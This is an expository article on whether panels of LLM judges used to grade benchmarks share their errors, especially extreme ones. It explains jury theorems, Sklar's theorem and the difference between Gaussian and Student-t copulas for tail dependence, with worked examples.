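# Do AI graders fail together in the extremes? Tail dependence and the Student-t copula in benchmark evaluation

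## Panels of AI judges and the assumption that they err independently

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. An ordinary program can grade short answers, such as a number or a letter, but law essays, diagnoses and summaries of spreadsheets need a reader. Human readers are slow and cost money, so benchmark developers commonly use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to grade these answers. A model used this way is called a judge, or grader. Several judges that grade the same items form a panel, and the panel's grade is usually a majority vote or an average.

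A panel of AI judges is worth its extra cost only if its members make different mistakes. The Student-t copula, a model from the statistics of joint extreme events, describes one way they might fail to do so. Under this model, two quantities reach extreme values together more often than their ordinary correlation would suggest. If judges' errors behave this way, a panel gives the least protection on the items where each judge is most wrong. It is harder than it looks to tell whether they do, and the answer depends on what the panel is meant to achieve.

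### How a language model grades

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and described its main forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example from 1 to 10. Either form can also give the judge a correct reference solution to compare against. In a small test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one.

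Pass-or-fail grading usually relies on a reference too. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI products read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts break each reference answer into single claims, 5,414 of them for the 120 hardest questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judge whether the product's response states each claim, and the majority verdict is used.

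The idea of using several judges goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), in which Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues worried that a single judge tends to favour answers from its own model family. They proposed a panel of three small models from three developers, with right-or-wrong verdicts decided by vote and scores from 1 to 5 averaged. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much. On another set, though, one member alone did very slightly better than the whole panel.

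Current benchmarks use the same method with newer models. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, takes the median of three judges so that one unusually severe or lenient marker cannot move the grade much. This protection fails when two judges stray in the same direction, because the median is then one of their scores.

Averaging has a similar limit, because it reduces errors that point in different directions but leaves a shared error unchanged. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used the mean of three AI judges' scores because doctors could not do all the grading. Ten models, 300 patient records and four scores for each required more than 10,000 gradings. The three judges were consistently stricter than the expert panels that scored a sample of 300. Averaging did not remove this shared strictness, so the researchers had to correct for it by calibrating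 against the experts' scores.

Papers rarely state the assumption that AI judges err independently. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, is an exception. It warns that its three-judge average is reliable only if the judges "do not share the same bias". It first reports that the three judges mostly agree, but this is weak evidence against a shared bias, which would also make them agree. Its comparison with a human expert is stronger evidence. The expert and the judges differed by at most one point on 98% of the graded checkpoints.

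### What counts as an error

A grading error is the judge's grade minus the reference grade. If the reference is 5 and the judge gives 9, the error is +4. A pass-or-fail grade is either right or wrong, and a judge's error rate is the share of items it gets wrong. The same applies when a judge chooses between two answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts a judge as correct only when its preference matches the reference preference exactly, ties included.

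Whether a judge's answer counts as an error depends on the reference label, which somebody had to produce. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the majority choice among 100 human annotators, and acknowledges that where people disagree a lot, this may be only the more popular opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) gives the example of an item on which humans split 60, 30 and 10 between three labels. The usual count treats a judge that picks the 30% label and a judge that picks the 10% label as having made the same error.

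Judges can also make the same error because the answer key is wrong. In the Office benchmark, the judges see the reference claim but not the source document. Experts check the claims beforehand, but if they missed a false one, all three judges could compare the response with it correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. A record of joint failures would not show whether the fault lay in the key or in the judges.

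Statisticians use quantiles to describe large errors without choosing a fixed number of points as the cutoff. The 0.95-quantile of a judge's errors is the value that 95% of those errors do not exceed. "Extreme" can then mean beyond a high quantile of that judge's own errors, so a steady judge and an erratic one each have a worst 5%. Errors at the top of the distribution are scores that were far too generous, and errors at the bottom are scores that were far too harsh.

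### The arithmetic of a panel

Two judges err independently if learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of their error rates. If each judge is wrong on 30% of items, both are wrong on 9% of them (0.3 × 0.3).

Correlation measures departure from this on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. For two pass-or-fail judges with the same error rate q, the formula is

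correlation = (share of items on which both are wrong − q²) / (q × (1 − q)).

Suppose the two judges are both wrong on 19.5% of items instead of 9%. The correlation is then 0.105 / 0.21, or 0.5. Zero correlation is the same as independence for a pair of pass-or-fail judges, but two judges' scores can have zero correlation and still be dependent, for instance in how often both are very far off.

The case for panels rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that voters choose between two options, that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the size of the group (for odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

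Take nine judges, each right 70% of the time. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) counts the ways to choose k judges out of nine. The majority is right when k is at least five:

| Judges who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 26.7% |
| 7 | 26.7% |
| 8 | 15.6% |
| 9 | 4.0% |
| 5 or more | 90.1% |

Three such judges would reach 78.4%, and five would reach 83.7%. A panel of nine mediocre judges would therefore be as accurate as one fairly good judge. The probability that all nine are wrong would be 0.3⁹, about 2 in 100,000.

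By the same arithmetic, nine independent judges of this quality are all correct about 2,000 times as often as they are all wrong, which makes a unanimous verdict look very reassuring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a recent handbook, recommends treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. If the judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time, that verdict is correct about 93% of the time. If they are not independent, the figure could be quite different.

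### Independence given the item

Judges in a panel can make correlated errors even though they normally do not see each other's grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as a standard mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witness, and if the witness lied convincingly, they will tend to be wrong together. For AI judges, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists shared training data, similar architectures and reused prompts among the common causes.

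An early experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows how a feature of the item can make judges' errors correlated. They took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the same list. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, from different companies, each failed on 21 of the 23, so they must have failed together on at least 19. GPT-4 failed on two. If padded answers are mixed into a large set of ordinary ones, an error by one judge is a sign that the answer is padded, and therefore that the other judge has also erred. The errors are correlated across the whole set even if, among the padded answers, each judge's few successes fall at random.

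Independence is different from independence given the item. Judges are independent given the item if, once we know which item they are grading, learning that one judge erred doesn't change the probability that the others erred. These probabilities are over repeated runs of the same judge, or over items just like this one.

Condorcet's calculation requires more than this weaker kind of independence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with 14 judges and a coin toss to settle ties. If every judge is right with probability 0.7 on every item, the majority is right 94% of the time. If half the items are hard (probability 0.51) and half are easy (0.89), the majority is right only 76% of the time, even though average accuracy is still 0.7 and the judges are still independent within each item. With nine judges,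 the majority's accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, and the chance that all nine are wrong rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 80 in 100,000.

Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, treat judges as independent given the true label. These common methods condition on even less than the item, since we can know that an answer should fail without knowing whether it is padded. They construct a case with three judges in which a method of this kind has every judge's individual accuracy right and still picks the wrong label with near-certainty.

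Trying to rescue the theorem by conditioning on everything the judges have in common runs into what the philosophers call a tension between independence and competence. The more we specify about an item, the more plausible independence becomes, but there will be some items on which each judge is usually wrong. If nine independent judges each have a 30% chance of being right on such an item, their majority is right about 10% of the time, and adding judges lowers that figure.

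### Three claims inside one question

To say that AI graders fail together in the extremes is to make three claims at once, and they need different evidence.

Judges' grading errors are correlated if the judges are wrong together more often than the product of their error rates predicts. There is already strong evidence of this. Kohli found that nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would predict fewer than one. Li and colleagues estimate that a panel of 32 judges provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

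Tail dependence is a stronger claim than correlation. It means that extreme errors coincide more often than the correlation implies, however rare an error must be to count as extreme. Independence is therefore the wrong baseline for testing it. Suppose two judges' errors follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with correlation 0.5. When one judge's error is in its worst 1%, the other's is in its own worst 1% about 13% of the time. Ordinary correlation is enough to produce this rate, which is thirteen times the rate under independence, and the rate falls towards zero as the cut-off becomes more extreme. Evidence for tail dependence has to show a rate that exceeds this kind of baseline and does not fall towards zero with it.

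For the same reason, a surprisingly high number of unanimous failures is only weak evidence of tail dependence. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 judges, each right 70% of the time, whose hidden tendencies to err shared one normally distributed factor and had a correlation of 0.5. This model has no tail dependence, yet all 14 judges were wrong on about one item in 66, compared with one in twenty million if they had erred independently.

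Pairwise correlation also doesn't determine how a panel behaves. In another of their examples, three judges are all right on 50% of items, two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Each judge is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between any two is about 0.52. The majority is right on 80% of items, slightly more than with three independent judges, yet all three are wrong on 20% of items instead of 2.7%. In the Student-t copula, too, a measured correlation doesn't determine the strength of tail dependence. *Chatterjee's rank correlation under Student-t dependence* (2026) notes that dependence is also governed by a second parameter, the degrees of freedom, and that no setting of the two gives exact independence, even with correlation at zero. There are hints that models answering questions all fail together more often than their correlation would predict. *When Does Combining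 Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 models were all wrong on 3.3% of items in one test, against 0.11% predicted from their correlation by a one-factor normal model. But that result rests on 16 items, the models were answering and not grading, and a faulty answer key could produce the same pattern.

The remaining claim is that the extreme errors occur on the items that matter most. No statistic computed from the grades alone can establish this. A panel might overrate a poem by four points and the safety of a diagnosis by one, and only the poem would show up in the tail. Judges could be correlated and tail-dependent, yet make their worst joint errors only on ambiguous, unimportant items. Testing this requires a record of each item's importance, made separately from the judges' grades. The Office benchmark has such a record, since its experts gave every claim an importance weight,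 but its headline accuracy counts all claims equally.

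## Sklar's theorem: separating each judge's habits from their dependence

To test for tail dependence, we first have to separate each judge's grading habits from the dependence between judges. These habits vary a lot. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B scored on average 23 points higher than the mean of nine human raters, and Qwen2.5-7B about 10 points higher. Newer models were harsher than humans in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). On six of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, all three language-model judges gave lower grades on average than the human raters did.

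A judge's margin is the distribution of its scores taken alone. A copula describes what is left of the joint distribution once we remove the margins, which is how far one judge's high scores fall on the same answers as another's. The American mathematician Abe Sklar introduced the term, Latin for "link", in 1959, together with the theorem that justifies separating the margins from the dependence.

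### From scores to ranks

Suppose a lenient judge scores six answers from 0 to 100, and a harsh judge scores the same six from 0 to 10. We rank each judge's scores separately, with 1 as the lowest.

| Answer | Lenient judge | Rank | Harsh judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 1 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 75 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 85 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
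| 6 | 95 | 6 | 8.1 | 6 |

The two judges give very different raw scores but rank the answers in nearly the same order. Statisticians usually convert ranks to a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing them by one more than the number of answers. Answer 6 then has a scaled rank of 6/7, or 0.86, for both judges.

Any increasing rescaling preserves the ranks. Teachers sometimes "curve" harsh marks with a square root, replacing a score s out of 10 with 10 × √(s/10). This turns the harsh judge's scores into 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 and 9, in the same order as before. The ordinary Pearson correlation rises from 0.81 to 0.87, while Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, stays at 0.89. Pearson correlation changes only under curved rescalings, not when every score is multiplied by ten or raised by 20 points.

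They can affect it enormously. Colonius (2015), in *An invitation to coupling and copulas*, gives the example of two lognormal variables, whose logarithms follow normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and σ. Let them rise and fall together perfectly, so that either one determines the other. Their Pearson correlation is then

(e^σ − 1) / √((e − 1)(e^(σ²) − 1)),

which is 0.67 for σ = 2, 0.16 for σ = 3 and only 0.01 for σ = 4. The rank correlation is 1 throughout.

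### The theorem

A judge's distribution function gives each score's rank within the whole population of answers. If X is the lenient judge's score, its distribution function F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. If 80% of this judge's scores are 90 or lower, then F(90) = 0.8, so a score of 90 has rank 0.8. We call the harsh judge's score Y and its distribution function G.

If F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the ranks U = F(X) spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the original scores. The reason is that

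P(F(X) ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

where F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the judge's scores. The same holds for V = G(Y). A copula is the joint distribution function of two variables, like U and V, that each spread evenly over this range.

Now let H(x, y) be the probability that X is at most x and Y is at most y. Sklar's theorem states that there is always a copula C for which

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)),

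and that C is unique when F and G are continuous. For continuous margins the proof is short. A score is at most x exactly when its rank is at most F(x), ignoring cases of probability zero, so

H(x, y) = P(U ≤ F(x) and V ≤ G(y)),

and the right-hand side is the joint distribution function of the ranks at the point (F(x), G(y)). Since F and G take every value between 0 and 1, there is no point at which C could be anything else.

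When grades are coarse, their distribution functions skip values between 0 and 1, so C is no longer unique. Pass-or-fail grades are the worst case. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, sees non-uniqueness as a symptom of a more basic problem, that margins and dependence separate cleanly only for continuous variables.

The theorem also has a converse, which Geenens found as a separate result in Sklar's French original. Any copula combined with any margins gives a valid joint distribution. We can therefore keep each judge's observed leniency and spread, and ask whether a Gaussian or a Student-t copula better fits the dependence between judges.

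### Independence, perfect agreement and the bounds

If two judges' scores are independent, the copula is C(u, v) = uv. If the judges always give an answer the same rank, it is C(u, v) = min(u, v). If one judge's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's, it is C(u, v) = max(u + v − 1, 0). Every copula of two variables lies between the last two:

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v).

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities add to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. In the example with six answers, both judges put answers 1 and 2 in their lower half, so C(0.5, 0.5) is 2/6, or 0.33. Independence would give 0.25, perfect agreement 0.5, and perfect opposition 0.

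The probability that both judges' scores exceed their own u-quantiles is 1 − 2u + C(u, u). For the top 5% (u = 0.95), this is 0.25% under independence, 5% under perfect agreement and zero under perfect opposition. The margins do not appear in the formula, so the copula alone determines how often the two judges' extremes coincide.

Perfect opposition is possible only for two judges. If a second judge reverses the first judge's ranking and a third judge reverses the second's, the third agrees with the first. In Colonius's terms, the lower bound is not a copula for three or more variables. This limits how far a panel can benefit from errors that cancel out. If three judges' errors all have the same correlation with one another, that correlation cannot be lower than −0.5.

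### How statisticians fit a copula

Fitting usually takes three steps. First, we estimate each judge's margin, either by choosing a standard distribution or by counting what share of its scores lie at or below each value. Second, we use the margins to convert scores into ranks between 0 and 1. Third, we choose a family of copulas and find the member that makes the observed pairs of ranks most probable.

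For a Gaussian copula, the last step is to estimate a correlation. We replace each rank with the standard normal quantile at that rank. With six answers, the ranks 1/7 to 6/7 become −1.07, −0.57, −0.18, 0.18, 0.57 and 1.07. We then pair the harsh and lenient judges' values for each answer and compute their correlation, which is 0.87. This is a simple estimate of the copula's correlation, but six answers are far too few to choose between copula families. A Student-t copula also needs an estimate of its degrees of freedom, and most of the information about that parameter comes from the rare pairs of ranks near 0 or 1.

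Hughes (2018) warns in *Sklar's Omega* that if we estimate the margins first and then treat them as known when we estimate the dependence, we understate the uncertainty in the dependence. Hughes proposes correcting this with the bootstrap, which means simulating many new data sets from the fitted model, repeating the whole procedure on each and measuring how much the estimates vary.

### Sklar's Omega: a Gaussian copula for agreement

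Hughes uses a Gaussian copula to measure how well raters agree. In the basic model, each rating of an item starts as a hidden standard normal variable. Hidden variables for the same item have pairwise correlation ω, and those for different items are independent. The normal distribution function turns each hidden variable into a rank, and the margin turns the rank into a score. Fitting the model gives an estimate of ω, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

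The usual alternative is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with what chance would produce. Hughes argues that alpha implicitly assumes normally distributed scores, and the simulations support this. For one set of scores with a bell-like shape and a true ω of 0.65, the median estimates were 0.65 for omega and 0.63 for alpha. For scores in five unevenly used categories and a true ω of 0.90, the medians were 0.90 for omega and 0.50 for alpha, and none of alpha's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The comparison favours omega, though, because the simulations treated ω as the correct answer, and alpha is not designed to estimate it.

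Omega also puts less weight on unusual items than alpha does. In a small data set of Krippendorff's, four raters sorted twelve items into categories and agreed on nearly all of them, but put item 6 into four different categories. Omega was 0.89 and alpha was 0.74, but without item 6 alpha would have been 0.85. Hughes counts this as an advantage, which is reasonable for summarising ordinary agreement but less so for studying extremes, where the unusual items are the evidence.

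The basic model assumes that all raters share one margin, so if one AI judge is more lenient than another, the difference counts as disagreement. It also assumes a Gaussian copula, which has no tail dependence unless ω is 1. Even a high estimate of ω therefore cannot be evidence for or against linked extremes, because the model excludes them by assumption.

This assumption is easy to miss because the software also offers a Student-t distribution, but only for the margin. Hughes compared normal, Laplace and Student-t margins on 323 pairs of measurements from a hip-cartilage study, using a Gaussian copula each time, and found that the Student-t margin fitted best. A Student-t margin makes extreme values more common in each set of measurements, but it does not make the extremes of the two sets more likely to coincide, as a Student-t copula would.

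### Scores and errors have different copulas

Two judges' scores should be strongly dependent, because both should respond to the quality of the answer. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus an error, where quality has a variance of 4 and each error has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the scores still have a correlation of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and a panel of such judges would be excellent.

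The copula of raw scores can show joint extremes where the judges made no error, and it can hide large errors they share. If a test contains a batch of flawless answers, all the judges will correctly give them top marks together. Suppose instead that two judges both give a 6 to an answer that deserves a 1. If 6 is near the middle of each judge's range, the answer falls near the middle of the copula of scores, even though it lies in the extreme upper corner of the copula of errors.

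As with the three judges of SecRespond, agreement alone does not show that judges are right. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests language models on magistrate-level legal tasks, reports that four judges ranked the models almost identically (0.984, where 1 means identical rankings). It suggests that the judges are responding to real differences in quality, but a shared preference for a certain style of legal writing could produce the same figure.

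To get from scores to errors, we need a reference grade for each answer. Here are the six answers again, with reference grades out of 10 and the lenient judge's scores divided by ten:

| Answer | Reference grade | Lenient judge's error | Harsh judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +3.0 | −3.6 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| 3 | 7 | +1.0 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 6 | +2.5 | −5.1 |
| 5 | 7 | +2.0 | −4.5 |
| 6 | 9 | +0.5 | −0.9 |

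The rank correlation is 0.89 for the scores but 0.03 for the errors. The choice of scale also affects the errors, though not the ranks of the scores. On the original scale, the harsh judge was further off on answer 5 than on answer 1, but after the square-root curve it is exactly two points too low on both. Rescaling the errors leaves their copula unchanged, but rescaling the scores before subtracting the reference can change it.

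By contrast, a constant error, such as leniency shared by two judges, changes the margins but not the copula. If we add 20 points to every score from two judges whose errors vary, the ranks of those errors stay the same. If both judges are always exactly 20 points too generous, their errors never vary, so there is no dependence to measure.

A Gaussian copula can include the reference grade as well. Hughes (2018), in *sklarsomega*, a paper on the accompanying software, describes a version with two correlations: ω_g between each rater and a gold standard, and ω_c between one rater and another. If the raters have nothing in common except what they get from the gold standard, then ω_c equals ω_g². The correlation that remains between two raters once the gold standard is known is

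(ω_c − ω_g²) / (1 − ω_g²).

With ω_g = 0.6, a correlation of 0.36 between raters is not evidence of shared error. A correlation of 0.6 would leave a residual correlation of 0.375.

The same reasoning applies, roughly, to Tiwari's two lenient judges. Their Pearson correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340. If human-rated quality were all that linked them, the correlation between the two judges would be about 0.09, the product of these figures. A much higher correlation would mean that the judges share something besides human-rated quality. Random noise in the average human score could explain little of the excess, because the human raters agreed closely (their average pairwise correlation was 0.97).

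The reference has to come from outside the panel. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, analysed the grades that 17 open models gave to 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. Their statistical model splits each grade into the summary's quality, the judge's severity, the criterion's severity and a residual, with a set of thresholds between grades. They also fitted it separately to human grades. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at 0.37, but the average sizes of the residuals correlated at only 0.15, so the AI judges and the humans mostly strayed from their expected grades on different items. However, these residuals can miss errors that the judges share. If all 17 judges overrate a summary on every criterion, the model's estimate of its quality rises and the residuals stay small.

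Errors in an outside reference can make judges look more dependent than they are. On all seven of their sets of graded texts, Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. They point out that a common offset or noise in the labels could produce this pattern. Converting errors to ranks removes a constant offset, but not the noise. If a reference grade is two points too low, every judge's measured error on that item is two points too high. If two judges' own errors and the reference noise are all independent with a variance of 1, the judges' measured errors will have a correlation of 0.5. If the reference is usually right but occasionally very wrong,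 this false dependence will be concentrated in the extremes.

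## Why the Student-t copula links extremes and the Gaussian does not

A rank correlation summarizes how two judges' errors move together across all items, most of which are ordinary. Studying the extremes requires a measure that uses only one corner of the copula.

Let U and V now be the ranks of two judges' errors on the same answer, with the most generous errors near 1 and the harshest near 0. The joint exceedance curve χ(u) is the probability that one judge's error is above its u-quantile, given that the other's is above its own:

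χ(u) = P(V > u | U > u) = (1 − 2u + C(u, u)) / (1 − u).

At every level, χ(u) is 1 − u under independence and 1 under perfect agreement.

The tail dependence coefficient λ is the limit of this probability as we make "extreme" ever rarer. There is one coefficient for each end of the scale:

λ(upper) = limit of χ(u) as u approaches 1,

λ(lower) = limit of C(u, u)/u as u approaches 0.

A λ of 0.25 means that about a quarter of one judge's most extreme errors coincide with extreme errors by the other, however strict the cutoff. If λ is 0, that share approaches zero as the cutoff gets stricter, and statisticians call the errors tail-independent or asymptotically independent.

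Probabilists write the limit as λ and extreme-value statisticians write it as χ, according to OpenTURNS's software documentation page *Tail dependence coefficients*. In *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, a review of tail independence, de Carvalho and Ramos (2012) use a logarithmic version of the curve, 2 − log C(u, u)/log u. This version has the same limit but equals 0 at every level under independence, so plots of the two versions are not directly comparable.

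### Sibuya's result

The statistician Masaaki Sibuya showed in 1960 that a Gaussian copula has λ = 0 whenever its correlation ρ is below 1. Even judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are tail-independent under this model.

To see why, take two errors X and Y that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now raise a cutoff x little by little. The share of items on which both errors exceed x loses two groups: those where X sits at the cutoff with Y above it, and those where Y sits at the cutoff with X above it. The share on which X exceeds x, whatever Y does, loses every item where X sits at the cutoff. Both shares shrink to zero, so by L'Hôpital's rule their ratio tends to the ratio of the rates at which they shrink. The two judges are interchangeable here, which gives

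λ = 2 × limit of P(Y > x | X = x).

When X equals x, Y is normal with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To reach x as well, Y has to lie

x × √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

standard deviations above its mean, and this distance grows without limit as x grows. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.58x. At the cutoff for the top 1%, Y needs to be 1.34 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 9% of the time. At the cutoff for the top 0.1% it needs 1.78 (3.7% of the time), and at the one-in-a-million cutoff 2.74 (0.3%).

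Under the Gaussian copula, when one judge has a large error x, the other judge's expected error is only ρx. As x grows, the gap between ρx and x widens but the spread around ρx stays the same, so the probability that the second judge's error also reaches x falls toward zero. The same argument applies to the lower tail.

De Carvalho and Ramos cite a 1961 result by Simeon Berman, which implies that a Gaussian panel of any size is tail-independent as long as every pair in it is. They also point out that real data are often tail-independent, so we can't dismiss λ = 0 in advance as a mathematical curiosity.

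### One divisor for the whole panel

The Student-t copula starts from the same correlated normal variables and adds a step. SAS's *The COPULA Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the recipe for simulating it. For a panel of judges it works like this:

1. Draw one standard normal variable Z for each judge, with the chosen correlations between them.
2. Draw one more number s, independently of the others, from a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When ν is a whole number, this is the sum of ν squared standard normal variables. Set S = √(s/ν).
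3. Divide every judge's Z by the same S.
4. Convert each result to a rank with the distribution function of a Student-t variable, which has a bell shape like the normal but heavier tails.

S is usually not far from 1, and then not much happens. When S is small, every judge's value moves away from zero at once. Here are three judges with ν = 4 and the same normal draws, first with an ordinary divisor and then with a small one:

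| Judge | Z | Rank if S = 1 | Z/S if S = 0.25 | Rank if S = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.85 | 4.8 | 0.996 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.79 | 3.6 | 0.989 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.23 | −3.2 | 0.016 |

None of the three normal draws is unusual, but the small S they share puts A and B in their most generous 2% and C in its harshest 2%.

The degrees of freedom ν determine how often this happens. With ν = 4, S falls below 0.5 in about 9% of draws and below 0.25 in about 0.7%. With ν = 30, it almost never falls below 0.5. As ν grows, S converges to 1, so dividing by it has less effect and the t copula approaches the Gaussian, as *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* (2026) notes.

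The judges' extremes are linked only if the judges share the divisor. If each judge had its own independent S, each margin would still be a Student-t distribution, but a joint extreme would usually need two small divisors on the same item, and λ would be 0.

### The formula for λ

The limit that gave zero for the normal distribution now gives a positive number. Suppose that X, one judge's value after the division, is very large. This is evidence that S was small, and a small S has widened the other judge's value too. When X equals x, Y follows a Student-t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, centred at ρx as before, but with a spread of

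√((1 − ρ²)(ν + x²)/(ν + 1)).

For large x, this spread grows in proportion to x. The gap between ρx and x also grows in proportion to x, so the number of spreads that Y has to cover levels off instead of growing forever. Doubling the probability of covering it gives

λ = 2 t_{ν+1}(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where t_{ν+1} is the distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom.

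For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is √(5 × 0.5/1.5) = 1.29. A Student-t variable with 5 degrees of freedom is below −1.29 with probability 0.127, and λ is twice that, or about 0.25. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0, the square root is √5 = 2.24, the probability is 0.038 and λ is about 0.08.

| Degrees of freedom ν | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
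| 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under a t copula, uncorrelated judges are still dependent, and the column for ρ = 0 shows how strongly their extremes are linked. Two judges can make their largest errors on the same items because they share S, even if the directions of their errors are unrelated.

A t copula with many degrees of freedom is hard to distinguish from a Gaussian copula in practice. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* (2001) estimates that values of λ up to about 5% are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a Gaussian copula can replace the t copula in that range. With ρ = 0.5, λ is well below this threshold at ν = 30 and slightly above it at ν = 10.

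A shared divisor produces tail dependence only if it makes large errors common enough. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* reports that elliptical distributions, the family that includes both the normal and the Student-t, have tail dependence if and only if their tails follow a power law. This means that the probability of exceeding a large value x shrinks roughly like x^(−ν). With ν = 4, each doubling of a large cutoff makes exceeding it about 16 times less likely. Under a normal distribution, each doubling reduces the probability by a much larger factor than the previous one did.

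### What λ leaves out

Since λ is a limit, it says little about the errors that a benchmark with a few thousand answers will contain. The whole curve χ(u) is more informative:

| Quantile u | Independence | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Student-t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
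| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two copulas agree exactly at the median, because dividing an error by a positive number doesn't change its sign. They are close at the 0.9-quantile and differ clearly only beyond the 0.95-quantile. In 10,000 graded answers, each judge has 100 errors in its most generous 1%. About 13 of these would fall on the same answers as the other judge's under the Gaussian copula, and about 29 under the t copula. In the most generous 0.1%, each judge has only ten errors, and the expected overlap is about 0.5 under the Gaussian copula and 2.6 under the t copula. The ratio between the models grows as the cutoff becomes stricter, but the counts become too small to confirm it.

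When the cutoff in the table becomes ten times stricter, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, joint extremes become 100 times rarer under independence, about 24 times rarer under the Gaussian copula and about 11 times rarer under the t copula. Because the t copula has tail dependence, its factor approaches ten with each further tenfold tightening, so joint extremes eventually become rarer at the same rate as single ones.

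A copula with λ = 0 can also have far more joint extremes at practical levels than one with a positive λ. With a Gaussian copula and ρ = 0.9, when the first judge's error is in its top 1%, the second judge's is too about 54% of the time. With a t copula, ν = 4 and ρ = 0, the figure is about 9%. For a panel run on a few thousand items, the Gaussian pair is the bigger concern, although only the t pair is tail-dependent.

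For tail-independent pairs, all of which have λ = 0, de Carvalho and Ramos recommend a second measure, which compares how fast joint and single extremes become rare. It equals 1 under tail dependence, 0 under exact independence and ρ for a Gaussian copula. We can use it to grade the strength of association among tail-independent pairs.

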